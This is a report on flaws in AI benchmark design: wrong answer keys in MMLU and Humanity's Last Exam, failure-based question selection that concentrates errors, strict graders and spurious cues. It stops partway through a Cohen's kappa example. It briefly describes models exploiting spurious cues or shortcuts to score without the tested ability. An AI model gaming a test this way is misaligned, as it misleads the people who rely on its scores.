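# Flaws in AI benchmark design: wrong reference answers, spurious cues and missing documentation

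## What a benchmark score rests on

An AI benchmark is a fixed test for AI models, made up of a set of questions or tasks, an answer key (or a program that checks the work), and a rule that turns a model's outputs into a number. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare models, track progress and judge whether a model can do something useful or dangerous. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the modern practice to the late 1980s. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, was tired of grand promises about AI and began to set concrete problems, with public data for building models and unseen data for scoring them.

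A benchmark can have flaws that its scores do not reveal. Some of its reference answers may be wrong. A model may also reach the reference answer in a way unrelated to the ability being tested. If the benchmark's makers kept poor records, others cannot easily check for either problem.

### From one question to a score

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. It covers 57 subjects, some at school level and some at professional level, and has 14,079 scored questions, called items. One item asks for the name of a bright W-shaped constellation in the northern sky and offers Centaurus, Cygnus, Cassiopeia and Cepheus as answers.

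Testing software such as EvalScope stores an item of this kind as a record containing the question, the options, a target letter and the subject. The target letter, here C, is the reference answer, also called the gold label, the ground truth or the answer key.

The software then builds a prompt from the record. In the version on Inspect's *MMLU* page, which documents a testing library from the UK government, the prompt tells the model to reply with the word "ANSWER" and a single letter. The model returns some text. A grader, in this case a few lines of code, looks for the letter and compares it with the target: C earns 1 and anything else earns 0. (A model that replies only with the word "Cassiopeia" has the right constellation and, under a strict grader, still earns 0.) After the last item the software takes the average:

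score = (1/n) × Σ g(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of items, xᵢ is an item, f(xᵢ) is the model's output, yᵢ is the reference answer and g is the grader. With four options per item, a model that guesses at random scores about 25% on average.

Even this simple sum can be calculated in more than one way. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers can average MMLU scores over all questions, or within each subject first and then over the 57 subjects. The two averages differ by several percentage points, and researchers often publish results without saying which one they used. The wording of the prompt can matter far more. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the small model Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with one common prompt style and 72.4% with another. A score therefore depends on the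 prompt, the grader and the averaging method as well as the model.

People can express one correct answer in many different words, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the language models being tested. Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem" of the field. Benchmark makers can get round it by restricting the possible answers, for example with multiple-choice questions, by having another model do the grading, or by paying people to do it. Most restrict the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on an exact match with a stored answer. Exact matching makes grading cheap and repeatable, but it also makes the score depend heavily on the stored answer.

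### From the score to the ability

Most people care about a benchmark score for what it implies beyond the questions on the test. Epoch AI's *MMLU* page describes the test as a frequent headline indicator of general knowledge in developers' reports on their models, but general knowledge covers far more than the test's 14,079 questions.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the inference as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M on a set of models F, together with some added assumptions A, support the inference I. They break the route from score to ability into steps, each with its own conditions, and one weak step can undermine the conclusion even if the others are sound. Generalization uses the score on these items to estimate the score on new items from the same source. It holds if the test data are independent of the model, form a random sample and are numerous enough. Extrapolation extends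 the result to other benchmarks for the same task, and conceptualization extends it to the task in general, for instance from one collection of photographs to image classification as a whole. Deciding what to do with the model requires further conditions.

Three more basic assumptions lie under that bridge, and they are the ones at issue here.

1. The reference answer is right and complete. C is correct for the constellation item, and no other output deserves the mark.
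2. A model cannot answer the item without the ability.
3. The benchmark's records let a user check the other two.

Adding more items does not help if the first assumption is false. As the number of items grows, the score converges to the rate at which the model agrees with the stored answers. If a fixed share of those answers is wrong, the score converges to the wrong quantity, even as its error bars shrink.

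The second assumption fails when the dataset contains a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the reference answer but isn't part of the task. For example, if exam writers tend to make the correct option longer than the others, a model that picks the longest option will earn marks without knowledge of the subject. Relying on such a cue is called a shortcut. Fresh items from the same writers carry the same cue, so the score may generalize to them without being evidence of knowledge.

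To assess the third assumption, a user needs to know who wrote the items, what material they used, who checked the answers, what changed later, and how hard the items are for people. Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, is a separate fault. It breaks the independence between test and training data that generalization requires, and it can do so even if every answer in the benchmark is correct.

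Construct validity is psychologists' term for the degree to which a score measures the ability that its makers say it measures. They developed the idea for tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and it suits benchmarks for "reasoning" or "safety" for the same reason. One classical check is whether scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity).

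*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied that check to 56 benchmarks and 53 models, and the benchmarks did badly on the second half. Benchmarks with different labels, such as knowledge and reasoning, ranked the models about as similarly as benchmarks that share a label. This could be because strong models are strong at everything, but that does less to explain why, in some cases, benchmarks with the same score format or task structure agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same ability. Those scores probably depend partly on the format.

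*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that the lack of evidence for construct validity leaves many benchmarks "largely useless". The figures it draws on come from Bean and colleagues, who found that 53.4% of their 445 benchmarks came with some evidence or argument for construct validity and nearly half had none. "Useless" is a stronger claim than these figures support. Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, in detail. They judged it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but warned that contamination has probably raised scores over time. They were more doubtful about reading the same score as a measure of logical reasoning.

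That fits the view, which Freiesleben and Zezulka take from educational testing, that a score is more or less valid for a particular use. Their main example is ImageNet, the photograph collection that dominated image recognition research in the 2010s. When other researchers rebuilt its test set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores are therefore decent evidence that one model is better than another, but poor evidence of how often a model will be right elsewhere.

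### Measures for yes-or-no questions

A plain average works tolerably for MMLU, where every item counts equally. It can mislead badly for a yes-or-no classifier when one answer is much more common than the other, as in medicine. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) explains the usual alternatives with real counts from 2,162 men. The test was PSA density, which is the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the volume of the prostate, and a result of 0.08 or more counted as positive. A biopsy supplied the reference answer.

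| | Biopsy: significant cancer | Biopsy: no significant cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 489 | 1,400 | 1,889 |
| Test negative | 10 | 263 | 273 |
| Total | 499 | 1,663 | 2,162 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test detects (489 of 499, or 98%). Specificity is the share of healthy people, here men without significant cancer, who test negative (263 of 1,663, or 16%). Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct (489 of 1,889, or 26%). Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct (752 of 2,162, or 35%). Calling every man healthy would be 77% accurate but would find no cancer.

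Sensitivity and specificity stay roughly constant when the same test is used on another population, but positive predictive value changes with how common the disease is. About half of the positive results would be correct if 1,000 of the 2,162 men had cancer, compared with about one in 200 if only 10 had it.

The cut-off is also a choice. Raising it to 0.15 lowers sensitivity to 72% and increases specificity to 57%. Most AI classifiers also output a number, and to compare two of them without choosing a cut-off, researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher number than a random negative one. Suppose two patients with a disease get 0.9 and 0.6, and two without it get 0.7 and 0.2. The sick patient has the higher number in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.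 The AUC also equals the area under a plot of sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every cut-off, which is where the name comes from. Like sensitivity and specificity, it does not depend on how common the disease is, so a classifier with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when real cases are rare.

All of these measures assume that the columns of the table are correct. Monaghan and colleagues say that, for simplicity, they assume the biopsy was right about every man. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* notes that doubts about tests used in this role have led medical writers to replace the phrase "gold standard" with the more modest "reference standard". Neither the AUC nor any figure computed from the table can show which features of a case a classifier responded to.

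### The European Commission researchers' review

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) brings together criticism of such faults from many fields. It covers about 100 publications from January 2014 to December 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. The seven researchers work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but the views are their own. They started from well-cited critical papers, read through the reference lists, and looked up later work that cited those papers. They did not search databases by keyword because nearly every paper about a model mentions benchmarks. A publication had to deal explicitly and mainly with the shortcomings of benchmarks, so proposing a new benchmark was not enough to qualify.

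The resulting list has nine groups of problems. One group covers how data is collected, annotated and documented. It includes benchmarks whose makers nobody can trace, noisy labels from crowd workers, missing human performance figures, and models that exploit spurious cues, such as the X-ray classifier that responded to chest drains instead of collapsed lungs. The other eight are weak construct validity, neglect of social context, narrow scope, commercial pressure, gaming, citation habits that turn a benchmark into a standard, the speed at which models outgrow their tests, and unforeseen dangers.

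This report groups collection, annotation and documentation together because spurious cues usually enter when researchers collect the data, wrong answers usually enter when annotators label them, and a later user would look for both in the documentation. The report draws on critical papers found by following citations. These can show what has gone wrong but not how often, because critics have little to write about when a benchmark has no faults.

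The faults matter more because people use the scores outside research papers. Biderman and colleagues observe that evaluations now serve as advertisements and that large investments depend on them. Governments rely on them too. Eriksson and colleagues list several parts of the EU's AI Act that involve benchmarks, including the accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems and the classification of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, reports in *Best Practice* (2026), its guide for outside evaluators, that the EU's code of practice for such models requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. According to the guide, an evaluation may have to assess the risk that somebody will misuse a model for cyberattacks. It also advises evaluators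 to check a benchmark's items by hand where they can.

The US standards institute NIST has agreed to support AI evaluation in federal purchasing. It has also begun testing models on data their developers have never seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. Hidden items are a sensible defence against contamination. But outsiders cannot check the reference answers while the items stay hidden, so anyone who relies on the scores has to trust that NIST has checked them.

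## How wrong reference answers get into a benchmark

Benchmark makers rarely write every reference answer from scratch. Some copy questions and answers from existing exams. Others pay people to supply the answers, extract them from documents with software, or ask experts to write new items. Each method introduces different kinds of errors.

### Copying from websites and exam papers

Students collected questions for MMLU, the 57-subject exam, from free online sources. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, looked up the original questions where they could and found that some answers had changed between the source and MMLU. For a virology question about the best current way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks, the answer marked correct in MMLU is to send EU and US army teams to West Africa. The question comes from a quiz for the textbook *Human Virology*, and the quiz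 has a different answer.

Many of the MMLU virology questions with wrong reference answers are easy. One describes a virus that emerges suddenly and spreads around the world, but the answer key marks something other than "pandemic" as correct. Gema and colleagues suspect that a program misread the source.

Reference answers can be paired with the wrong questions when a program extracts them from a PDF. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, a benchmark of 255,854 questions from fifteen years of Taiwan's national examinations, which the government publishes as PDFs. The official answers sit in a grid, and a program that extracts the text may not get the cells in question order. It also tends to join the first cell in a row to the row's label. If the program is off by one cell, every question gets its neighbour's answer. The totals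 still look normal, and the team caught the error only by checking individual questions against their knowledge of the subject. They now match answers to questions by position on the page.

Copying can also ruin a question while leaving its answer intact. Some of MMLU's econometrics questions refer to an "equation 16" that appears nowhere in the question. Huang and colleagues had the same problem with missing figures. They wrote a filter that removed 6,113 questions that depended on one, and thought that had solved the problem. A second pass through all 148 subjects found 2,180 more broken questions, most of which also needed a figure. One asked for the name of the muscle marked with a star. Bad questions that a filter misses are harder to count than good ones it removes by mistake, because they look just like the rest.

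The official answers themselves seem very accurate. In 31,312 groups of questions repeated from year to year, the official answers agreed 99.91% of the time, and only two of the 27 apparent disagreements were real conflicts. This check would miss a mistake that the examiners repeated every year. Even so, when a benchmark is built from professional exams, most of the risk of wrong reference answers probably comes from errors in copying the official ones.

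Sometimes nobody can tell whether an error was in the source or was introduced in copying. One formal logic item in MMLU marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although both mean "F and L and not C". Some logic textbooks require the extra brackets, so the answer might make sense in the course it came from. MMLU's makers didn't document their annotation well enough for anyone to check.

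### MMLU-Redux

Gema and colleagues also measured how common such faults are. They drew 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and 14 expert reviewers checked all 5,700 items by hand. The reviewers first judged whether the question was clear, then whether the options were. If both were clear, they counted the correct options, and if there was exactly one, they compared it with MMLU's answer key. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, sorts faulty items into five types.

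| Error type | Example or typical cause |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | The question refers to an equation that is missing |
| Unclear options | A program took part of the question for option A and dropped option D |
| No correct option | Somebody cut five options to four and removed the right one |
| Several correct options | One option is a synonym of the reference answer |
| Wrong reference answer | The key marks something other than "pandemic" |

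More than 9% of the sampled questions had a fault. The sample had 100 questions from each subject, and adjusting for the subjects' different sizes lowers the estimate for MMLU as a whole to 6.49%. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of its sampled questions. About a third of the virology sample had a wrong reference answer (the paper's text gives 30% and its chart 33%), and about one question in seven was unclear. Logical fallacies came next at 26%, and college chemistry was above 20%.

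These figures include unclear questions as well as wrong answers, so fewer than 6.49% of MMLU's reference answers are wrong. The reviewers also disagreed on some questions. Three of them rated the same questions in five subjects, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On whether a question had any fault, kappa was 1.0 for formal logic and 0.95 for college chemistry, but only 0.67 for virology. The 57% figure for virology is therefore less certain than it looks, although the subject clearly has a serious problem.

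### Crowd workers

Crowd workers are people paid to do small labelling tasks online. Gema and colleagues write that these workers may mislabel items because they don't know the subject or because they work to suit their own incentives. A worker paid a fixed sum per item earns more by answering quickly.

Benchmark makers often collect several answers per item and take the majority. This removes careless slips, but it can make a wrong reference answer more likely when annotators lack the knowledge to answer correctly. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question independently. If each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If the question is misleading and each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 32% of the time, less often than one person answering alone.

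Most people can check that the W-shaped constellation in the MMLU example is Cassiopeia. Far fewer crowd workers can check how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, a question in the newer benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Makers of difficult benchmarks have to turn to experts for such questions.

### Labels extracted from written reports

Radiologists write a report on every X-ray examination, so a hospital with hundreds of thousands of X-rays also has expert reports on them. Software can search these reports for diseases and attach the results to the images as labels. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) explains that several of the largest public chest X-ray datasets, including MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14, got their labels this way.

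In one example from MIMIC-CXR, a patient with a history of lymphoma had a fever and was X-rayed to check for pneumonia. The radiologist concluded, "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia," but the software labelled the image as pneumonia.

Denied and uncertain findings are both common sources of error when software labels X-rays from radiologists' reports. If a radiologist writes that she cannot exclude an effusion (fluid around the lung), the software has to turn that into a label. CheXpert has a separate label for uncertain findings, while ChestX-ray14 often forces them into yes or no. Errors can also arise because a report usually covers a whole examination. If the examination produced two images, both get the same labels, even if the disease is visible in only one.

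In 2019 a board-certified radiologist compared about 700 images from two public datasets with their labels. One dataset was ChestX-ray14, which has 112,120 chest X-rays. The positive predictive values of its labels (how often an image with the label shows the disease) were mostly between 10% and 30% lower than the dataset's documentation stated. The radiologist also found labels that grouped quite different kinds of cases, and labels that confused different meanings of a term.

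The other dataset, MURA, contains 40,561 X-rays of the upper limb, labelled "normal" or "abnormal". Its labels were more accurate, except for worn joints (degenerative joint disease), where they missed about four cases in ten (a sensitivity of 60%) and had a specificity of 82%.

One radiologist can be wrong, and the doctor who wrote the original report may have known things that the image does not show, such as the patient's history. Some of the labels that failed the review may describe a disease that the patient really had, but they are still poor reference answers for a benchmark that gives a model only the image. Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists review a sample of labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and these radiologists also disagreed with a substantial share. A model tested on such labels can be marked wrong for a correct answer, and it can raise its score by learning to repeat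 the software's mistakes.

### Experts whom nobody checked

Experts who write new questions also make mistakes. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked Humanity's Last Exam, whose 2,500 questions come from nearly 1,000 specialists, and published some of the errors it found.

One question concerns speculative decoding, a way of making language models faster. A small draft model proposes the next piece of text, and a larger target model accepts or rejects it. The probability of acceptance is

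r = min(1, P_target / P_draft)

where the two Ps are the probabilities that the two models give to the proposed text. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The expert's answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips do the two calculations in slightly different ways and the results do not match perfectly. That is a reasonable remark about hardware, but it does not answer a question about the algorithm. A model that gave the textbook answer would have got no credit.

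Another question describes a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The stored answer for the site of the damage was the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem. Zhai and colleagues changed it to the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nuclei. In a mathematics question, the expert's general formula gave wrong values even in small cases that can be worked out directly.

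Any other specialist with enough time could have caught these errors, but specialists are expensive and, for very narrow subjects, hard to find. The harder a benchmark is, the more its makers have to trust the question writers' answers.

### Selection by model failure

Makers of difficult benchmarks often test each candidate question on current models and keep only the ones the models get wrong. This removes easy questions, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong and the question is kept.

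In a set of 1,000 candidate questions, 50 might be broken. If models can solve 90% of the 950 sound questions and none of the broken ones, the makers throw out the 855 solved questions and keep 145. The share of broken questions rises from 5% to about 34%, even though the filter adds no new errors.

In general, let e be the share of candidates that are broken and a the share of sound candidates that models solve. The share of broken items after selection is then

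e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The table gives some values.

| Broken before selection | Models solve 50% of sound items | Models solve 90% | Models solve 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 84% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |

The problem grows as models improve. Even with the same writers and the same care, makers who filter questions with a better model are left with fewer sound ones, so broken questions make up a larger share of the benchmark.

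The denominator of the formula is the share of all candidate questions that the filter keeps, so dividing the original error rate by that share gives the same result. A filter that keeps one question in five multiplies the error rate by up to five.

"Up to" is needed because models do not fail every broken item. They may pick the stored wrong answer by luck or by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the question. If they match the stored answer on 20% of the broken items, the 34% in the example falls to about 30%. If human reviewers afterwards caught half of the broken items and removed no sound ones, the 34% would fall to about 21%, which is still four times the original rate.

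A filter that keeps more of the questions concentrates errors much less. Huang and colleagues also made a set of questions about everyday life in Taiwan. A language model first checked each answer against its source passage, and the team dropped the 256 of 2,939 items that failed. They then kept every remaining question that at least one of seven models got wrong, which was 1,696 out of 2,665, or 64%. This selection can have raised the share of wrong answers by a factor of 1.6 at most.

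### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) used a much stricter filter. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI organised it after leading models passed 90% on MMLU. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author.

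*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the organisers' paper, sets out the selection rule. Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on leading models, using four models if it included images and six if it was text only. If the question required an exact answer, all of the models had to fail. If it was multiple choice, one model could get it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Another model, GPT-4o, marked each response against the contributor's own answer. Nobody else had checked that answer yet, so if the contributor was wrong and every model was right, GPT-4o would have marked them all wrong and the question would have passed.

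The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to review. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews and helped the contributors improve it. In a second round, organisers and trained reviewers approved the final set. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that the 13,000 submissions were narrowed to 6,000 candidates, and then to 2,500 public questions and a private set.

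Reviewers did not have to verify a contributor's whole solution if this would take more than five minutes. They mainly checked whether the question followed the guidelines. Five minutes is not long to check a graduate-level problem that every leading model has just answered incorrectly, and these questions most need a full check.

The organisers knew about this weakness. After the first release, they invited the public to report errors and recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of the questions in full. According to the project's leaderboard page, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the reporting programme ended on March 21, 2025. The organisers removed correctly reported errors and questions that a web search could easily answer, then finalised the set of 2,500 questions on April 3.

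### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, examined the finished Humanity's Last Exam in July 2025 and estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had wrong or misleading answers (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), FutureHouse's literature-search agent, Crow, and independent experts checked the official answers to the 321 chemistry and biology questions without images against published research. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

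FutureHouse blamed the selection rule and the five-minute limit. It said they favoured trick questions, such as which noble gas made up the smallest share of the Earth in a particular year.

A conflict with published papers is good evidence of an error but not proof, because papers can be wrong or out of date, and HLE explicitly accepted questions based on unpublished research. FutureHouse also relied partly on its own AI agent to judge questions that contributors had chosen because AI models disagreed with their answers. Some of the 29% could be the agent's mistakes, though the experts' involvement makes it unlikely that most of them are.

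The organisers replied in a revised version of their paper. They had run two audits of 300 questions each, in which outside experts reviewed the questions and the question writers could answer objections. They used the first to find and fix common faults. From the second, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. After FutureHouse's criticism, they reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions separately and got about 18%. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every question that at least one expert disputed, a method they said was close to FutureHouse's.

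They gave several reasons for preferring the lower number. Sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter and that the others had missed. Some answers came from a contributor's own laboratory work, so a literature search would not confirm them. Some multiple-choice questions asked for the most plausible option, which need not be perfect.

The point about reviewers is strong. A lone expert can easily be wrong about a question outside their exact field, so it makes sense to let the contributor respond. But contributors had prizes and co-authorship at stake, and some may have persuaded reviewers to change their minds. The other two reasons are weaker defences of the benchmark. If only the contributor can confirm an answer, other people have no good way to check it. And although the organisers explained the "most plausible" rule to their reviewers, the standard instructions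 for models do not include it.

The gap between the two sides is smaller than the gap between their headline numbers. For chemistry, biology and related fields, estimates of the share of faulty questions range from 18% to 29%, depending on how much disagreement is needed to count a question as faulty. Even the organisers' 15.4% for the whole exam is more than twice the estimate for MMLU. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2026 journal version of their paper, which describes every solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

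### Does the selection rule explain the errors?

About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts (19%) produced questions that the models failed, so by the formula, the filter could have multiplied the error rate by roughly 5.4. An initial error rate of 3.3% would then be enough to leave 18% of the final questions broken, and 5.4% would be enough to leave 29% broken. Both starting rates are plausible, since about 6.5% of MMLU's questions have faults and nobody selected those for defeating models.

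This calculation is crude. The 70,000 attempts probably include many rewordings of the same question, because a contributor whose question failed to stump the models could change it and try again. This might have produced more broken questions, since making a question ambiguous is one way to stump a model. Human review must also have removed some of the broken questions. And HLE's questions are harder than MMLU's, so experts would probably have made more mistakes in them under any selection rule. The figures fit the selection explanation well, but they do not rule out this simpler one. A better test would be to audit a sample of the questions that the models solved, which should contain far fewer errors if selection is to blame.

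### Later verified versions

FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that both Crow and human experts had approved. Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the written solution, and several AI models tried each question eight times. In-house experts then accepted 668 questions unchanged. For questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and the in-house experts settled on a final version, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain.

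The share of sound questions is probably higher than 27% (668 questions). Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the written solution, which plays no part in scoring. The uncertain group includes many questions in engineering and the humanities, which the team did not try to repair because their correct answers are hard to establish objectively.

The scores that Zhai and colleagues report can be used to estimate how often the team changed a question or its answer. GPT-5.2, for example, gained 9.95 percentage points on the full set of text questions and 38.04 points on those with such a change. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up 9.95/38.04 of the set, or about 26%. The results for four of the other six models in the table also give 26%, and the remaining two give 24% and 29%. About a quarter of the text questions therefore had a fault in the question or the answer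 that the team thought worth correcting, although some of these were only errors of notation.

That is close to FutureHouse's figure, but it covers all subjects and comes from a different method. It may be too high, because AI models helped to suggest the corrections and Alibaba's experts may sometimes have accepted the models' suggestions when the contributor was right.

The same results allow a check on the assumption that models fail every broken item. On the uncorrected versions of the changed questions, the seven models scored between 8% and 20%. The assumption is slightly too pessimistic, then, but not far off. (These were newer models than the ones that the organisers used for selection.)

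The organisers maintain their own corrected version, HLE-Rolling, using comments from outside experts. Scale Labs announced the latest release on September 17, 2026, after a year of cleaning. In that release, the organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from their private set. This keeps the exam difficult, but it also selects again for questions that models find hard. Questions that models find easy are mostly sound, so removing them raises the share of broken questions among the rest. HLE-Rolling will become more accurate only if the organisers find errors faster than they retire good questions.

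## When one reference answer is not enough

Even when the reference answer is correct, a benchmark that stores only one answer per item can wrongly reject other outputs, for four reasons. A model may give the stored answer in a form that the grader does not recognise. The question may have several correct answers. Its wording may allow two readings with different answers. Or experts may interpret the question the same way and still disagree about the answer.

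### The right answer in another form

Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a benchmark in which the stored answer to one question was "$5". The grader marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong.

A correct formula can also be marked wrong because it is written differently from the reference answer. One physics question describes three identical balls tied together with a rope and a fourth ball resting on top, and asks for the tension in the rope. The reference answer is √6P/18, where P is the weight of one ball. The model GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which is the same quantity, as multiplying the top and bottom by √6 shows. The grader compared how the two formulas were written and gave the model no credit.

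Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check 308 apparent failures on six physics benchmarks. The physicists blamed the question or its reference answer for 194 of them, the grader for 95 and the model for only 19. Most of the grader's mistakes came from PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which grade by fixed rules. There the grader had rejected a correct answer in 88 of 130 cases. On two benchmarks that use a language model in grading, it had done so in 7 of 120. (Most of the 308 were questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so these are not error rates for whole benchmarks.)

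These mistakes are easy to miss because the question and the answer key both look fine. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) points out that reviewers have to read the models' outputs to find them. According to the team's summary for the Stanford AI Lab, people inspected the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as scored on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and found about 30 faulty. Roughly 28 of those had a grading problem, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong answer. Programming benchmarks have a similar weakness when their tests reject valid solutions.

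### Short answers about images

In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when models answer questions about images. In one case, a model identified the airline in a photograph of a jet as "Air France". The stored answer was "Airfrance", so the grader marked the model wrong.

The team ran six models on six benchmarks with more than 41,000 questions in total. A language model then reviewed about 37,000 answers that the official graders had marked wrong. It was given the question, the stored answers and the tested model's answer, but not the image, and judged whether the answer meant the same as a stored one. The table gives the range for the four models with openly available weights.

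| Benchmark | Subject of the questions | Marked errors that were acceptable | Rise in score after correction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA | Text in photographs | 28–48% | 7.5–10.8 |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 21–32% | 3.4–6.1 |
| DocVQA | Documents | 19–46% | 1.4–2.9 |
| InfographicVQA | Infographics | 7–9% | 1.8–3.7 |
| ChartQA, human-written | Charts | 7–14% | 2.2–3.0 |
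| ChartQA, machine-generated | Charts | 0–4% | 0–0.5 |

The rise in score is the model's official error rate multiplied by the share of those errors that are in fact acceptable answers. DocVQA scores rose so little because most models already scored above 90% and had few errors to reclassify.

The type of answer matters too. On questions with answers in several parts, about 39% of the answers the graders marked as errors were correct. The figure was 36% on questions that asked the model to read out text, and 21% on those with numbers, dates or yes-or-no answers. There are only a few ways to write "4", but a model asked what a sign says might answer "STOP", "Stop sign" or "It reads STOP".

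The correction hardly changed the rankings. Among the four open models, it swapped one neighbouring pair on TextVQA and one on DocVQA. The gaps between models' scores changed more. On ST-VQA, Gemma 3's lead over Llama 3.2 grew from 1.4 points to 3.7. A developer who decided what to fix from the answers officially marked wrong would also waste time, since up to half of them were not failures to understand the image.

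The reviewing model seems reliable enough for these conclusions. People checked 570 of its verdicts, and when it called an answer acceptable, they agreed 97.6% of the time. A second language model gave nearly the same pattern across benchmarks. But both models reviewed only answers that had been marked wrong, so the correction could only raise scores, and any wrong answers that the graders had accepted still counted as correct.

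### Several correct answers and ambiguous questions

The stored answers to a TextVQA question about what kind of drinks are on ice include "soda" and "coca cola", and both are correct. If the benchmark had stored only "soda", an exact-match grader would have marked the more specific answer wrong. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem when another option is a synonym of the reference answer, as in some MMLU items.

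A longer list of answers solves the problem for the drinks question because the question is clear. An ambiguous question needs a different fix. CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, has an item about the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical model of a magnet. The item asks for the lowest energy to three decimal places but does not give the formula for the energy. Physicists write that formula in two ways, one with quantities half as large as the other. Each term multiplies two of these quantities, so the two energies differ by a factor of four, and each is correct under its own convention. The physicists working with Ansari and colleagues fixed the item by adding the formula.

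Specialists can easily leave out an assumption that seems obvious to them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) analyzes the changes that experts made to 17 questions in BIXBench, a set of data-analysis tasks in biology. It counts 24 faults, 21 of them in the instructions. One question asked for an "average density" without specifying which average, and another did not define "site".

An added sentence can clarify a term such as "average density", but it cannot settle a question on which people hold different views. A Thai expert who reviewed ThaiExam, a benchmark built from Thai examinations, found reasoning questions that depend on cultural norms and have no single correct answer. Experts can also disagree about medical images, even when they are all looking for the same disease.

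### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two people give the same answer. This can be misleading, because people who answer "no" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the MMLU-Redux team used for its reviewers, corrects for that:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two radiologists each examine the same 100 X-rays for a disease:

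| | B: disease | B: no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: disease | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: no disease | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

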